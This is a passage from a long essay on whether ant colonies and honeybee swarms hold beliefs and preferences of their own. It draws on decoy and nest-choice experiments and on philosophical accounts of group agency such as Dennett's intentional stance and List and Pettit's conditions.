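Some inconsistent choices are harder to justify. In one experiment with acorn ants, more colonies chose a poor nest that was getting darker than a good one that was getting brighter, although colonies tended to choose the better nest when conditions stayed the same. The ants may have been anticipating where the trend would lead, which would be reasonable. Or ants that arrived late in the process may have had more influence on the choice.

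Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, argue that any group that decides by positive feedback risks being inconsistent. In their model, the more support an option has, the more recruits it attracts. If attraction grows more than proportionally with support, one option can come to dominate, but only when the flow of recruits is large enough. The required flow rises with the number of options, so a group that recruits fast enough to settle on one of two options may stay scattered among three. At one setting of the model, 36% of individuals end up at the best of three options and 32% at each of the others. With a much larger flow, nearly everyone gathers at one option, but chance differences early on can lead them to one that isn't the best.

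On this account, adding a worthless option can change a group's apparent preference even if the group misjudges none of the options. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* changes its choice of food when more foods are available, and Nicolis and colleagues attribute this to its very strong feedback. They think ants avoid this effect because recruitment by tandem run grows only in proportion to the number of ants already recruiting.

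That explanation may understate how sensitive ants are to extra options. Once a nest reaches its quorum, ants switch sharply to carrying nestmates there, and Nicolis and colleagues acknowledge that this complicates the explanation. If crowds formed at several nests early on, a colony might become as sensitive to an extra option as the slime mould. Honeybee swarms look even more vulnerable, because in the model by Reina and colleagues, adding a third equally good site can deadlock a swarm that would have chosen between two.

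*Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* reports direct evidence of intransitivity, though only in a detailed simulation of *T. albipennis* colonies. The decoy experiments do not refute this result, because a chooser can ignore decoys and still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A when it meets options two at a time.

### From consistency to preference

Even if colonies are as consistent as the experiments suggest, inferring from this that a colony has preferences of its own has two weak points.

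The comparison with lone ants may be unfair. A *Temnothorax* worker almost never has to choose a home alone, and natural selection has not shaped her to do it, as Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge. An isolated ant visits several nests because no other ants are there to visit them, and it is in those circumstances that decoys and overload affect her choices. Inside the colony, her choices might be consistent. A fairer experiment would find ants in intact colonies that happened to visit both main nests and the decoy, and test whether their recruitment shifted as the lone ants' choices did.

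Results from these ants also do not establish a general rule that groups are rational and individuals are not. In *No evidence of a decoy effect in bees*, Armand (2026) gave individual bumblebees a choice between two equally rewarding artificial flower heads, one of which had extra flowers with no reward. The empty flowers did not affect the bees' choice, and a review of earlier work found very little support for decoy effects in bees.

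The other weak point is the one that the Homeostat illustrates: consistency can come too cheaply. Two radioactive atoms with different average lifetimes would pass every test in the worked example. The shorter-lived atom would usually decay first, a third atom would leave the odds between them untouched, and any three kinds of atom would form a transitive order. Nobody thinks that a box of atoms prefers one decay to another. If each scout sees one nest and responds to it by a standard of her own, much of the colony's consistency may be of this sort. Consistency isn't necessary for preference either, or the many people whom decoys sway would have none. (Whether a thing must be rational to be an agent at all is a larger question.)

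Unlike an atom's decay, a colony's behavior serves an outcome. A colony whose nest is destroyed keeps searching and recruiting until it is housed, and it corrects for a poor nest's early lead. It weighs one feature of a nest against another, and experience can change those weights. These facts are much better evidence of a preference-like state than consistent choices alone. They let an observer predict how a colony will choose between an unfamiliar pair of nests, at least when the two differ in brightness.

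The evidence so far does not show that the preference belongs to the colony rather than to its ants. In a 2018 experiment, lone ants choosing between two nests picked the good one about 84% of the time, and colonies did so about 82% of the time. Ants and colonies agree on simple comparisons, such as whether a small entrance is better than a large one, and the colony's preference plausibly comes from its ants. A colony's ranking is more likely to differ from its members' when features conflict. If some workers care more about light and others about entrances, the colony could trade one for the other at an average rate that no single worker shares.

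A mathematical model by Hagmann, Golman and Miller suggests that a colony could avoid uncertain nests even if none of its ants minded uncertainty. The model combines recruitment with a quorum, and its groups less often chose an option when their members' perceptions of its quality varied more. Carnegie Mellon University calls this "systemic risk aversion" because it arises from how the group decides. Real ants showed no such aversion to a nest that was good half the time and poor the other half, but that nest's quality changed over time, whereas in the model the ants disagree about a nest's quality.

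## Whether a colony holds information that its members lack

A colony can act on a preference for dark nests only if something in it carries the information that a particular nest is dark, and few of its ants can compare the available sites. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (2025) describes recruitment in house-hunting ants as feedback that "incorporates new data into the collective representation". The phrase presupposes that the colony has such a representation, which is the point in dispute.

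### What a colony's belief about a nest would be

A belief-like state about a nest would have to vary with the nest's quality, last for a while, guide the move and sometimes be wrong. As in a swarm, the best candidate is the number of scout ants committed to each site at a given moment.

A colony's behavior can vary with the quality of its nest without the colony holding information that its members lack. Doran, Stumpe and colleagues (2016), in *Exploration adjustment by ant colonies*, let each of ten colonies live for a week in each of five nests, from poor to excellent, and then filmed the ants that came out to explore an empty arena. The better the nest, the fewer trips the ants made, so the number of trips carries information about the nest. But all the ants live there, and any of them could sense for herself how dark it is, so explaining this result doesn't require a colony-level state.

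Information about a possible new nest starts out in far fewer ants. Suppose a colony's nest breaks open near two cavities, one dark and one bright. A scout enters the dark one and it meets her standard. So far, the colony's only information about that cavity is in her brain, as a memory of the route and a readiness to recruit. She leads a nestmate there, and the nestmate inspects the cavity and starts recruiting too. Later, nine ants are going in and out of the dark cavity and three in and out of the bright one.

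The information is now spread over twelve brains, but part of it is outside them, in the positions of the ants. A scout in the dark nest keeps meeting nestmates, while a scout in the bright one seldom does. Once the meetings are frequent enough, scouts in the dark nest begin carrying the rest of the colony over. The state that guides the move therefore consists of what the scouts remember and where their bodies are. (In a honeybee swarm, it would also include the dances.)

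This distribution can carry much more information than any ant in it. In the threshold model, an ant accepts a good nest on 76% of visits and a poor one on 24%. Suppose a nest is equally likely to be good or poor. If one ant accepts it, the odds that it is good rise to about 3 to 1. If ten ants inspect it independently and seven accept it, the three rejections cancel three of the acceptances, and the odds are (76/24)⁴, or about 100 to 1. A colony can't use all of this information, because an ant that rejects a nest goes elsewhere and its rejection isn't counted.

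A scout has some of this information too, but she can feel the crowd only in the nest she is in. No ant can detect that the dark nest has three times as many supporters as the bright one, but there is no good evidence that anything else in an ant colony responds to that ratio either. The ants' behaviour fits the content "this nest is good enough to move into" better than "this nest is better than that one".

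An uneven distribution of ants among nests need not carry any information about the nests' quality. *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* describes colonies that had an intact but poor home and a choice of four identical new nests. The colonies moved about 90% of their members into one of the four, even though it was no better than the other three.

### Colonies against lone ants

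If a colony pools information that single ants lack, it should do better than they do when two nests are hard to tell apart. Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013) tested this with whole colonies and isolated workers in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*. One nest stayed dark while the experimenters varied the other from glaringly bright to almost as dim as the first (Yong 2013, *Madness of Crowds*).

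When the difference in brightness was small, colonies chose the darker nest more often than lone ants did. Both improved as the difference grew, but the lone ants improved more and overtook the colonies. In the easiest tests, lone ants chose the darker nest 90% of the time, while colonies peaked at 80%.

Sasaki and colleagues explain both results by positive feedback, which turns a difference that is barely noticeable on one visit into a large difference in numbers. A recruit inspects a nest before she recruits anyone to it, so ants test the nest again in each round of recruitment. If two nests start with equal support and the darker one gains supporters 10% faster in every round, it has 2.6 times as many after ten rounds.

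Feedback also amplifies a lucky start. If five ants find the brighter nest and only one finds the darker, the darker nest needs 17 rounds at the same 10% advantage to catch up. The colony may well reach a quorum at the brighter nest before then. Sasaki told Yong that this can happen even when one site is much better, because the ants at the bad site don't know that the other exists. A lone ant usually visits both nests, so it can easily see a large difference between them.

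A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how colonies can do better than single ants in the hard test but worse in the easy one. Suppose early luck settles 40% of moves and favours each nest equally often, so the colony is right in half of them. In the other 60%, the colony follows the majority of 25 ants that judge independently. If a single ant is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 85% of the time, and the colony is right in 20% + (60% × 0.85) = 71% of moves. If a single ant is right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, but the colony is right in only about 20% + 60% = 80% of moves. Early luck would probably matter less in the easy test, because ants would more often reject a very bright nest.

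Feedback may not be the only explanation. *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units* reports the same pattern in a simulation of yes-or-no units, where a larger group is more likely to include units that can tell two similar options apart. Under either explanation, the group makes the fine distinction, although nothing in it has to compare the options.

In the model in *Decentralized decision making by an ant colony* (2021), a colony can end up in the better site through tandem runs and the quorum, even when most of its scouts individually select the worse one. If real colonies did this, it would be hard to call the colony's state a sum of its scouts' choices. The model's predicted decision time is close to the measured one, but that agreement doesn't test whether a real colony can go against most of its scouts.

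### Whether locking in on the worse nest is a mistake

A colony that commits to the brighter nest, the worse of the two homes, may have made a mistake that none of its ants made. The scouts there correctly judged that the nest met their standards, and they correctly detected a crowd. They had no opinion of the darker nest because they had never seen it.

This could be ignorance, though, rather than a false belief. A person who rents a noisy flat because she never heard of the quiet one next door need not believe anything false. The comparison fits best if no scout had found the darker nest. If some scouts had found it and were still recruiting when the quorum formed at the other, the colony did contain the relevant information, but the number of scouts at each nest favoured the worse one.

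Even then, the numbers were wrong only if they stood for which nest was better. If a crowd stands only for "good enough", a crowd in an acceptable but inferior nest is accurate. A colony would make a clearer mistake if a crowd built up in a nest that most of its ants would reject. (What makes a state stand for one thing and not another is a matter for theories of representation.)

*Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates* treats poor collective choices as exceptions to the usual advantage of choosing together, and cites cases from both foraging and house-hunting ants. For example, foraging colonies that find a poor food source first have trouble switching to a better one later. The usual explanation is that the chemical trail to the poor source has become too strong for a new trail to compete with. Atlas of Science's *The memories of individual ants can make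 the whole colony less flexible* offers another explanation, that the ants remember the old source and keep going back to it. A colony's failure to switch therefore doesn't show whether the outdated information is in the trail or in the ants' memories. To find out, biologists have to remove the trail or the ants that remember the old source.

### Nests explored in advance

House-hunting ants inspect possible homes while their own is still intact. Franks, Hooper and colleagues (2007), in *Reconnaissance and latent learning in ants*, gave colonies a week to explore a nest worse than their own. They then added a second nest, identical to the first, and destroyed the old home. The colonies strongly preferred the unfamiliar nest. Because the two nests were equally poor, something must have preserved the effect of the week's exploration. This is called latent learning, which doesn't affect behaviour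 until the animal has a use for it.

The 2007 experiments showed no matching attraction to good nests that the ants had explored. Stroeymeyt, Giurfa and Franks (2010), in *Improving Decision Speed, Accuracy and Group Cohesion through Early Information Gathering*, suspected that the arena was too simple. In a single dish 22 centimetres across, ants could find any nest easily and gained little by knowing the way. They built a larger arena of five dishes joined by tunnels, with the new nests in the outermost dishes. Each colony moved twice, once after a week with access to at least one of the new nests and once without that access.

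| Nests available for the move | Colonies | Effect of a week's access |
|---|---|---|
| One good nest | 24 | Colonies found it and began carrying sooner |
| Two identical good nests, one of them familiar | 33 | Colonies favoured the familiar nest, though 29 still split at first |
| One good nest and one mediocre nest, both familiar | 22 | Colonies moved faster and favoured the good nest more strongly |

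In the last of these tests, all 22 colonies were in the good nest after a day when they had explored beforehand, compared with 17 of the same 22 when they had not. Exploring in advance made colonies faster and more accurate because they had already taken the time to inspect.

The ants knew where the familiar nest was. They reached it sooner than an unfamiliar one, but they were no quicker to explore the dead end on the other side of the arena. Several ants were usually inside the familiar nest when the move began, so the colony's advantage may have come simply from having ants already there. However, colonies with more ants there did not start carrying measurably sooner. Memory and chemical marks were therefore the most likely explanations.

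Stroeymeyt, Franks and Giurfa (2011), in *Knowledgeable individuals lead collective decisions in ants*, studied the role of ants that already knew a nest. The same three biologists later isolated the effect of memory in an experiment described in *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants*. Sixteen colonies had access to a good nest for a week. Just before the move, the experimenters removed any ants inside and replaced the nest with a fresh copy that no ant had entered, so the first ant to arrive would find no nestmates or scent marks. Sliding doors then admitted only that ant and, once she began recruiting, the ants that she and her recruits brought.

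All 16 of these first ants recruited, compared with 10 of 16 when the colonies had never had access to the nest. Six of the 16 started carrying before any other ant had been inside. The first ants also spent about half as long in the nest before they began. With no crowd and no marks to respond to, they must have brought the information with them. The experimenters had not recorded which ants visited the nest during the week, so they couldn't be sure that every first ant had been there. But in an earlier experiment with the same layout, all the first ants had visited the nest beforehand.

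That earlier experiment also recorded how often each ant visited the familiar nest before the move. The biologists used these records to estimate how likely ants were to start carrying nestmates into it when none were already inside.

| Visits before the move | Estimated chance of carrying without a crowd |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 to 16 | 0 |
| 17 to 36 | 0.23 |
| 37 to 271 | 0.89 |

When the frequent visitors recruited to an unfamiliar nest, they depended on a crowd as much as the other ants did. They relied on their own information only where they had plenty of it, so they were not simply bolder than the rest.

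These results show that particular ants hold the information about good, familiar nests, but the group determines how much weight that information gets. Frequent visitors commit early, and their recruiting affects what less informed ants find when they arrive. In simulations, this helped colonies settle on the nest that most of the informed ants knew, provided that at least 87.5% of them knew the same one. No ant has to know which nest the majority favours for this to happen. With a more even division, early commitment made colonies more likely to split.

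### Marks that outlast a visit

Ants can also leave information on surfaces. Some ants, for example, mark ground around their nest that the colony has found hospitable. *The Bayesian superorganism* calls such marks "externalized memories" in its subtitle. If an ant left a mark that any nestmate could read, and died before another ant found it, the mark would be a clear case of information that the colony has and its living members lack. It would affect the colony only when an ant came across it.

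Chemical marks probably contribute to the ants' aversion to poor nests. The 2007 experiments suggested that the ants used both marks and visual cues, so the information may be partly on the nest and partly in the ants that remember the surroundings. A mark is shared information only if it deters ants other than the one that left it.

The evidence on marks is mixed for good nests. *Information gathering prior to emigration in house-hunting ants*, Stroeymeyt's 2010 doctoral thesis, concludes that chemical cues and contacts inside a familiar nest let uninformed ants benefit from what their nestmates have learned. But Stroeymeyt and her colleagues (2017) found that marks inside a familiar nest made no significant difference to how soon carrying began. Uninformed ants also responded to crowds in the same way whether or not their nestmates had explored the nest. The later evidence suggests that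 marks are unimportant for good nests, though crowds clearly matter.

Cronin (2013), in *Conditional Use of Social and Private Information Guides House-Hunting Ants*, studied ants that use pheromone trails when they move nests. An existing trail strongly influenced their choice between two equivalent nests. It had less influence if it led to a type of nest they slightly disliked, and none if they strongly disliked that type. A trail can give an ant information she lacks, but she can disregard it after inspecting the nest herself.

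### When the nest changes

A belief-like state about a nest should change when the nest changes. In the experiment where nests alternated between good and poor, the speed at which ants gathered depended on how often the nest was good.

The number of ants in such a nest can serve as a record of its past. With the acceptance rates from the threshold model, 100 visits spread evenly over time produce about 37 acceptances if the nest is good a quarter of the time, 50 if it is good half the time and 63 if it is good three quarters of the time. The number of acceptances depends on how often the nest has been good, but an ant that visits once learns only what it was like at that moment. An ant that returned several times might form her own average, however, and only records of individual visits could rule that out.

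Recruitment seems to affect this record. The ants in the experiment with alternating nests led hardly any tandem runs. According to Science News' *Rock ant decisions swayed by six-legged social media*, colonies can choose between fluctuating nests by something like their average quality, but they choose differently when ants start leading nestmates to the sites. This may be because the number of ants reflects a nest's quality over time only while they arrive independently. A follower's arrival time depends on when her leader set out, so the number no longer reflects the nest's good and bad periods evenly.

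In *Flexibility of collective decision making during house hunting in Temnothorax ants*, Sasaki, Colling and colleagues (2015) gave colonies a choice between two nests of different quality and, at different points in the move, abruptly switched which one was better. Colonies could change their choice to the now better nest before the quorum, but were much less likely to once carrying had begun.

This happened because ants that led tandem runs continued to monitor the nest's quality and were more likely than carriers to stop recruiting when that quality fell. Carriers had committed to the nest and no longer assessed it. So before the quorum, a colony updates its state because its ants update theirs. But the group also affects the ants. Reaching a quorum turns leaders into carriers, so the number of ants at the nest determines whether they keep taking in new information.

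Carrying nestmates to a nest that has become the worse one is a better candidate for acting on a false belief than lock-in is. The colony's state matched the nest when that state formed, and it continued to guide the move after the nest changed. The mistake is obvious, but each carrier is out of date in the same way, so the mistake is not the colony's alone. Lock-in may be a mistake that no ant has made, but it is doubtful whether it is a mistake at all.

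### What individual memory cannot explain

Individual memory is enough to explain why ants quickly accept a good nest they have explored, and why carriers continue after a nest has deteriorated. Explaining the aversion to familiar poor nests may also require marks, but not a pattern of commitment across the colony. The evidence for a colony-level state is the fine discrimination of brightness and, more tentatively, the response to nests whose quality fluctuates. In both cases, the number of ants at a site can reflect something about the site that a single visit does not reveal.

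The records of visits add direct evidence that this number guides the move. Ants with little or no experience of a nest practically never started carrying into it while it was empty, even after inspecting it, but they did when a quorum was inside.

A sharper test would be to confine 20 uninformed nestmates in a barely acceptable nest, leave a better one open nearby, and see whether scouts that accepted the worse nest started carrying nestmates there at once. If they did, the colony would be acting on a crowd size unrelated to the nest's quality, even though each scout had judged the nest correctly. To explain the move, an observer would have to mention both the crowd and what the scouts had learned from their own inspections.

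## Attributing attitudes from behaviour

Some philosophers, called interpretationists, think that a system has beliefs and preferences if an observer can predict its behaviour reliably and efficiently by treating it as a rational agent. What happens inside the system matters only because it produces the behaviour. They would therefore start with a colony's behaviour rather than search for a belief inside it.

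### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who did much to develop this view, often illustrates it with a chess computer. An opponent could in principle predict the computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but hardly anyone could do so in time. It is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the position, and then look for its best move. Dennett calls this the intentional stance.

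An observer who takes the intentional stance assumes that the system is rational. She works out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose. She then predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. Dennett holds that if her predictions are generally reliable, even if some fail, the system really has the beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them.

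Many people resist that last step. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* describes a common response, instrumentalism, which treats beliefs ascribed to groups as useful fictions. An instrumentalist could agree that we can successfully predict a swarm's behaviour by saying it "prefers" large boxes, and still deny that the swarm prefers anything.

Almost anything behaves in a way that fits some set of attitudes. Dennett's example is a lectern that wants to stay exactly where it is and believes that it is there. These attitudes reliably predict that the lectern will stay put, but anyone who knows that lecterns don't move by themselves would predict the same. Attributing attitudes is therefore worthwhile only when the same prediction would otherwise need much more information or work.

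The method isn't restricted to single bodies, so an observer can apply it to a swarm without a new principle. She assumes that the swarm wants a roomy, sheltered cavity and knows about the sites its scouts have reported, and predicts that it will fly to the best one. She doesn't need to know which bee danced for which site. If each of 300 scouts is uncommitted or supports one of two boxes, there are 3³⁰⁰ possible arrangements, a number with 144 digits, and she can ignore almost all the differences between them.

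A biologist can model a colony's choice without following every bee. The equations for stop signals, for example, track only three quantities. The intentional stance, which treats the colony as having beliefs and preferences, is worth taking only if it can compete with models this simple.

### What makes a group an agent

According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit hold that three conditions are necessary and jointly sufficient for agency. As List states them in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, an agent has beliefs about its environment, desires or goals about what to achieve there, and a capacity to act on those goals in line with those beliefs. The conditions don't include consciousness. Cats and dogs meet them, and a sophisticated robot could, as could a group if its organisation gives it such states and it acts through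 its members.

List calls a group agent's attitudes "corporate attitudes". He distinguishes them from common attitudes, which every member holds and knows the others hold, and from aggregate attitudes, which only summarise what the members think. A swarm can't have a common belief that one box is best, since most of its bees have no opinion about it.

Aggregate attitudes are a more serious rival explanation. One of List's examples is a betting market on an American presidential election. A bet pays one dollar if the Democrat wins, so a trader who thinks the Democrat has a 60% chance will pay up to 60 cents. The market price therefore reflects the traders' combined confidence, but List does not take it to show that the market is an agent. The number of scouts at a nest box is like this price because it also results from what individuals do and reveals something about their judgments. However,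 List says that aggregate attitudes need not guide the group, while the number of scouts does guide the swarm, because reaching a quorum starts its preparations to leave.

List helped to model swarms, but the groups he offers as likely agents in his paper are human ones, such as courts, companies and states. Applying his conditions to a swarm therefore extends his account. Bees have no shared plan to form a group agent, but that need not rule the extension out. A later survey, also called *Group Agency*, reports that List and Pettit think a group agent can arise without a joint intention in some circumstances.

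Pettit discusses insects himself, so his account doesn't need to be extended to cover them. "How to Tell if a Group is an Agent" addresses the question of evidence, and *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023) gives a test that suits colonies well. An agent must adjust how it pursues its goals as circumstances change. A sunflower that tracks the sun doesn't qualify, because it copes with too little variation, but a robot that stands fallen bottles upright does if it can deal with bottles of different sizes in different places.

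Pettit contrasts a corporation with strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. The strangers act together, but nothing about them as a group determines what they would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A corporation has procedures that determine what it would do in other situations, and these procedures survive changes of staff. By this test, a swarm is much more like the corporation. Experiments have shown how swarms respond when a favoured box gets worse, and a swarm goes on choosing while new dancers replace those that drop out.

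Pettit writes that ant colonies and beehives act for discernible goals "in the manner of a single biological agent". He thinks human group agents differ because their members knowingly go along with what the group requires, and because the group speaks and makes commitments through a spokesperson or an agreed procedure. He says insects play their parts more or less mechanically, like cells. They certainly don't agree to a set of rules for the group, but his description may underrate the scouts, whose reports vary a good deal and who can reject a site that others have advertised.

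The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen applies interpretationism to organisations. In *Collective intentionality and the social sciences* (2002), she argues that certain groups are literally intentional agents. In one of her examples, fuel prices rise, and an observer who assumes that the Ford Motor Company wants to avoid losses and believes that fewer people will buy large vehicles can predict that it will discount those vehicles. Her book *Groups as Agents* describes interpreting groups as "just an extension of our practice of making sense of individuals".

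However, in *Interpreting Organizations*, Tollefsen requires more than successful prediction; an agent must also deliberate from a rational point of view that is a "locus of authority and responsibility". Her account would therefore be difficult to extend to insects. One could call the dances a deliberation, but nothing in a swarm checks whether the swarm's attitudes are consistent or answers for them, whereas Ford's managers can be asked to do both.

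### A better site, a damaged site and an equal pair

The table applies List and Pettit's conditions to a swarm in three situations. The attitudes in each cell are those that an observer taking the intentional stance would ascribe to the swarm.

| Condition | A better site turns up | The favoured site gets worse | Two sites are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The new site is better | The favoured site is no longer the best | Both sites are good |
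| Goals | To live in the best site available | The same | The same, which favours neither site |
| Action | Switch support to the new site | Turn to another site | Pick either site and go there |

Four of the five swarms chose a 40-litre box over several 15-litre ones, as an observer who took the intentional stance would have predicted. The fifth swarm missed the large box because the two scouts that found it never danced. The observer can explain this failure by saying that the swarm didn't know about the box, although two of its bees had been inside. This is reasonable enough, since a person can also fail to take in something that her eyes have registered. But the observer has to know about dancing before she can say what the swarm believes, because she can't work out from rationality alone which of the scouts' discoveries count as the swarm's information.

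The stance also works well when a site gets worse. When experimenters widened the entrance of the large box, swarms turned to a smaller one. The observer could have predicted this by assuming that the swarms' goal stayed the same and only their belief about the large box changed.

If the chosen site were damaged in the last minutes before take-off, a rational agent that noticed would cancel the flight. The swarm probably wouldn't, because by then its preparations continue even if the number of scouts at the site falls. The observer could reply that people also stop reconsidering once they have made up their minds. But to predict when a swarm stops reconsidering, she has to know how the quorum and the piping work.

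An observer who treats a swarm as a single agent can't be expected to predict which of two equally good sites it will choose, any more than which of two identical tins a shopper will take. But she should expect it to go to only one. One swarm instead split in the air after crowds had formed at both of its boxes. No consistent set of beliefs and desires leads a single agent to set off in two directions. The bees reached one of the boxes on their second attempt, so the prediction was right about the eventual outcome but wrong about the first attempt. Unlike a description of one agent with one aim, a model that tracks the number of scouts at each site can represent a divided swarm.

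### How a group's judgment can depart from its members'

Even a very predictable group might have no attitudes beyond those of its members. List and Pettit's main reason for thinking otherwise is the discursive dilemma, which arises when a group has to judge several logically linked propositions.

For example, three friends are deciding whether to rent a house. They agree that they should take it if and only if the roof is sound and the rent is affordable.

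| | The roof is sound | The rent is affordable | They should take the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each friend is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for taking the house and rejects the conclusion. The friends can avoid this inconsistency by voting only on the roof and the rent and letting those results decide. The group then judges that it should take the house, although two of its three members think it shouldn't.

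Now suppose Carla changes her mind about both reasons and decides that the roof is sound but the rent is too high. She still thinks they shouldn't take the house, and Ana and Ben haven't changed their minds about anything. But a majority now finds the rent too high, so the group rejects the house. The group has reversed its judgment about taking the house, even though no member has changed their mind on that question.

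List points out that an aggregate attitude to a proposition depends only on the members' attitudes to that same proposition. The friends' procedure doesn't work this way, and he suggests that its results may be better seen as the attitudes of a potential group agent. Pettit, in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that the dilemma will arise for any group that avows purposes, and that such groups are bound to resolve it by imposing "the discipline of reason" on the group's judgments as a whole.

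In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen uses these procedures to argue against the idea that treating a group as an agent helps to predict what it does. Members often have an incentive to misreport their views on questions they care less about in order to get their way on those they care about more. With the original judgments in the table, Ben can block the house by pretending to think that the roof is unsound. The group will then hold that the roof is unsound, although two of its three members privately believe it is sound. An observer who expected the group to believe what its members' evidence supported would get both the belief and the decision wrong.

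Moen's argument concerns groups of people and seems weak when applied to insect colonies. Scouts' reports can be erratic, but scouts share an interest in a good home and have no obvious reason to mislead one another. A swarm may therefore be easier to interpret than a committee in this respect.

### Whether colonies face the dilemma

When a colony looks for a home, a scout inspects several features of a cavity but gives one overall response to it, so the colony doesn't settle linked propositions. Like a committee that votes only on the conclusion, it has no collective judgment about the entrance that could conflict with its judgment about the site. It also pursues a purpose without avowing one, in Pettit's sense.

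If a colony followed the majority of its ants in choosing between each pair of nests, its preferences could be inconsistent even if every ant's were consistent. Suppose a third of the ants rank three nests in the order P, Q, R, another third rank them Q, R, P, and the rest R, P, Q. Two thirds of the ants then favour P over Q, two thirds favour Q over R, and two thirds favour R over P. Real ants seldom see enough nests to rank them, but different standards among the ants might have a similar effect, and one simulation of an ant colony has produced inconsistent choices of this kind.

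Even so, the parallel leaves out what interests Pettit most, which is that a company's board could revise its rankings if somebody pointed out the cycle. Nothing in an ant colony detects or corrects such a cycle.

A swarm's state can also depend on how the sites are arranged, as well as on its scouts' judgments. If five identical boxes are close together, the number of scouts that approve of a box at that spot might be the same as if there were only one, but a quorum takes longer to form. Brouwer, Ferrario and Porello (2020), in *Hybrid collective intentionality*, discuss a human case in which a group's attitudes depend on something besides its members' attitudes. The board of Boston's transport authority can agree to raise fares, but its agreement is a decision only if an official who isn't on the board has opened the session. List and Pettit allow that a group's organisation can affect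 its attitudes, but they expect any such difference to show up in how its members act or are disposed to act. The five-box case fits that expectation, because the scouts are spread across the boxes, but it doesn't fit the idea that the swarm's state is a tally of opinions.

Colonies may have attitudes even though they face no true discursive dilemma. A cat meets List's conditions without having members inside it who vote on premises. Without such a dilemma, though, defenders of colony attitudes can't use the best-known argument for group minds, and have to rely on the way crowds guide the colony.

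### The thermostat objection

A thermostat set to 20 degrees seems to meet List's conditions too. One could say that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees, believes the room is at 18, and turns on the heating for that reason. List accepts thermostats as trivial agents and says that they "need not worry us", which is consistent with his definition because it sets no minimum complexity. But this is a problem for anyone who considers a swarm's preferences an interesting discovery, because by the same definition a thermostat would have preferences too.

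Interpretationists can reply that talk of attitudes is pointless for a thermostat, because "it turns on below 20 degrees" is just as short and predicts just as much. A swarm's choices are harder to summarise. Scouts assess at least six properties of a cavity. If each property had only two values, there would be 64 kinds of cavity and 2,016 possible pairs for a swarm to choose between. An observer could list the swarm's choice for each pair, or she could find a ranking based on six weights that gives the same results. If the ranking also works for pairs she hasn't tested, she can predict the swarm's choices without testing and listing every pair.

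Weighing six features isn't enough to show that a swarm has attitudes, since a fruit-sorting machine could do the same. But the swarm better meets Pettit's demand for flexibility. The sorter has a fixed response to each piece of fruit, while a swarm that lacks a good site keeps searching, and one that has found a site can abandon it, wait out a storm or try again to reach it. Dennett replies similarly to the thermostat objection in "True Believers" (1981), arguing that the more ways engineers gave a thermostat to detect and change the temperature, the fewer interpretations of its states would fit. On this view, no sharp line separates thermostats from believers, and a swarm is well above a simple thermostat on the scale between them.

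A scale will not satisfy everyone. *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* requires a group's states to have original intentionality, meaning that they are about something in their own right rather than only appearing to be. Pacherie (2026), however, writes in *Agency* that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency. A standard that excluded thermostats by requiring something close to human deliberation would probably exclude a single bee as well as the swarm.

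### Whether the threshold rule makes colony attitudes redundant

If each ant accepts or rejects a nest by her own standard, and the ants start carrying nestmates to a nest once enough of them have accepted it, a biologist can predict where the colony will go from these individual responses alone. It is then unclear what attributing beliefs or preferences to the colony would add.

Statements about what the colony prefers don't depend on the threshold rule. If biologists found that ants remember nests and compare them, they would have to rewrite the account of each ant but could still say that the colony prefers dark nests. Biologists also can't yet make the prediction from the ants' thresholds, because nobody has measured them, but this is a weaker reply because later measurements could fill that gap.

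Comparing honeybees with *Temnothorax* ants tests this reply, because individuals in the two groups follow different rules. Bees grade sites in their dances, whereas ants only accept or reject them.

| Generalisation about colonies | Honeybee swarms | *Temnothorax* colonies |
|---|---|---|
| They usually move into the better site | Four out of five chose the large box | About four in five chose the good nest |
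| A better site can overcome a rival's early advantage | One won after a delay of nearly four hours | One won although it was nine times further away |
| They can change course early on if the sites change | Three swarms did | Colonies could do so before the quorum |
| They call off the move if the crowd at the site disappears | Yes, until the final stage | No, once carrying has begun |
| They settle on one of two equal sites more readily if both are good | A model predicts this | Divided colonies reunited more readily when both nests were poor |

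The first three generalisations hold for both bees and ants despite their differences, which is good evidence that the colony-level description captures something that neither individual rule captures alone. The last two don't hold for both, though the comparison in the bottom row is loose because the divided ants were already living in the nests. An observer would need to know the individual rules, not only that both colonies wanted a good home, to predict that bees would stop preparing to move when the crowd disappeared while ants went on carrying nestmates into an empty nest.

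So the reply works for broad statements about which site a colony will end up in, but much less well for what it does in a tie or after a quorum. It also doesn't show that colonies have attitudes, because a generalisation can hold across different mechanisms without describing an attitude. For example, wire and cloth sieves both let sand through and hold back gravel, but neither prefers gravel.

Beliefs and preferences combine to produce behaviour, and either can change while the other stays the same. The sieve has no counterpart to this. Ant colonies show both kinds of change. Before reaching a quorum, colonies could change their choice when the better nest became the worse one, as if they had the same preference and new information. After a series of choices between nests that differed only in entrance size, more colonies chose a nest with a small entrance over one with a dark interior.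 Their information about the nests was the same, but their priorities had changed.

An observer could make both predictions by treating the colony as an agent. She might also make them by treating each worker as an agent and adding what she knows about recruitment, since the workers may have learned to care more about entrances. Under interpretationism, she can ascribe the preference to both the workers and the colony, and has no reason to choose between them when both descriptions yield equally good predictions.

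## Attributing attitudes from internal organisation

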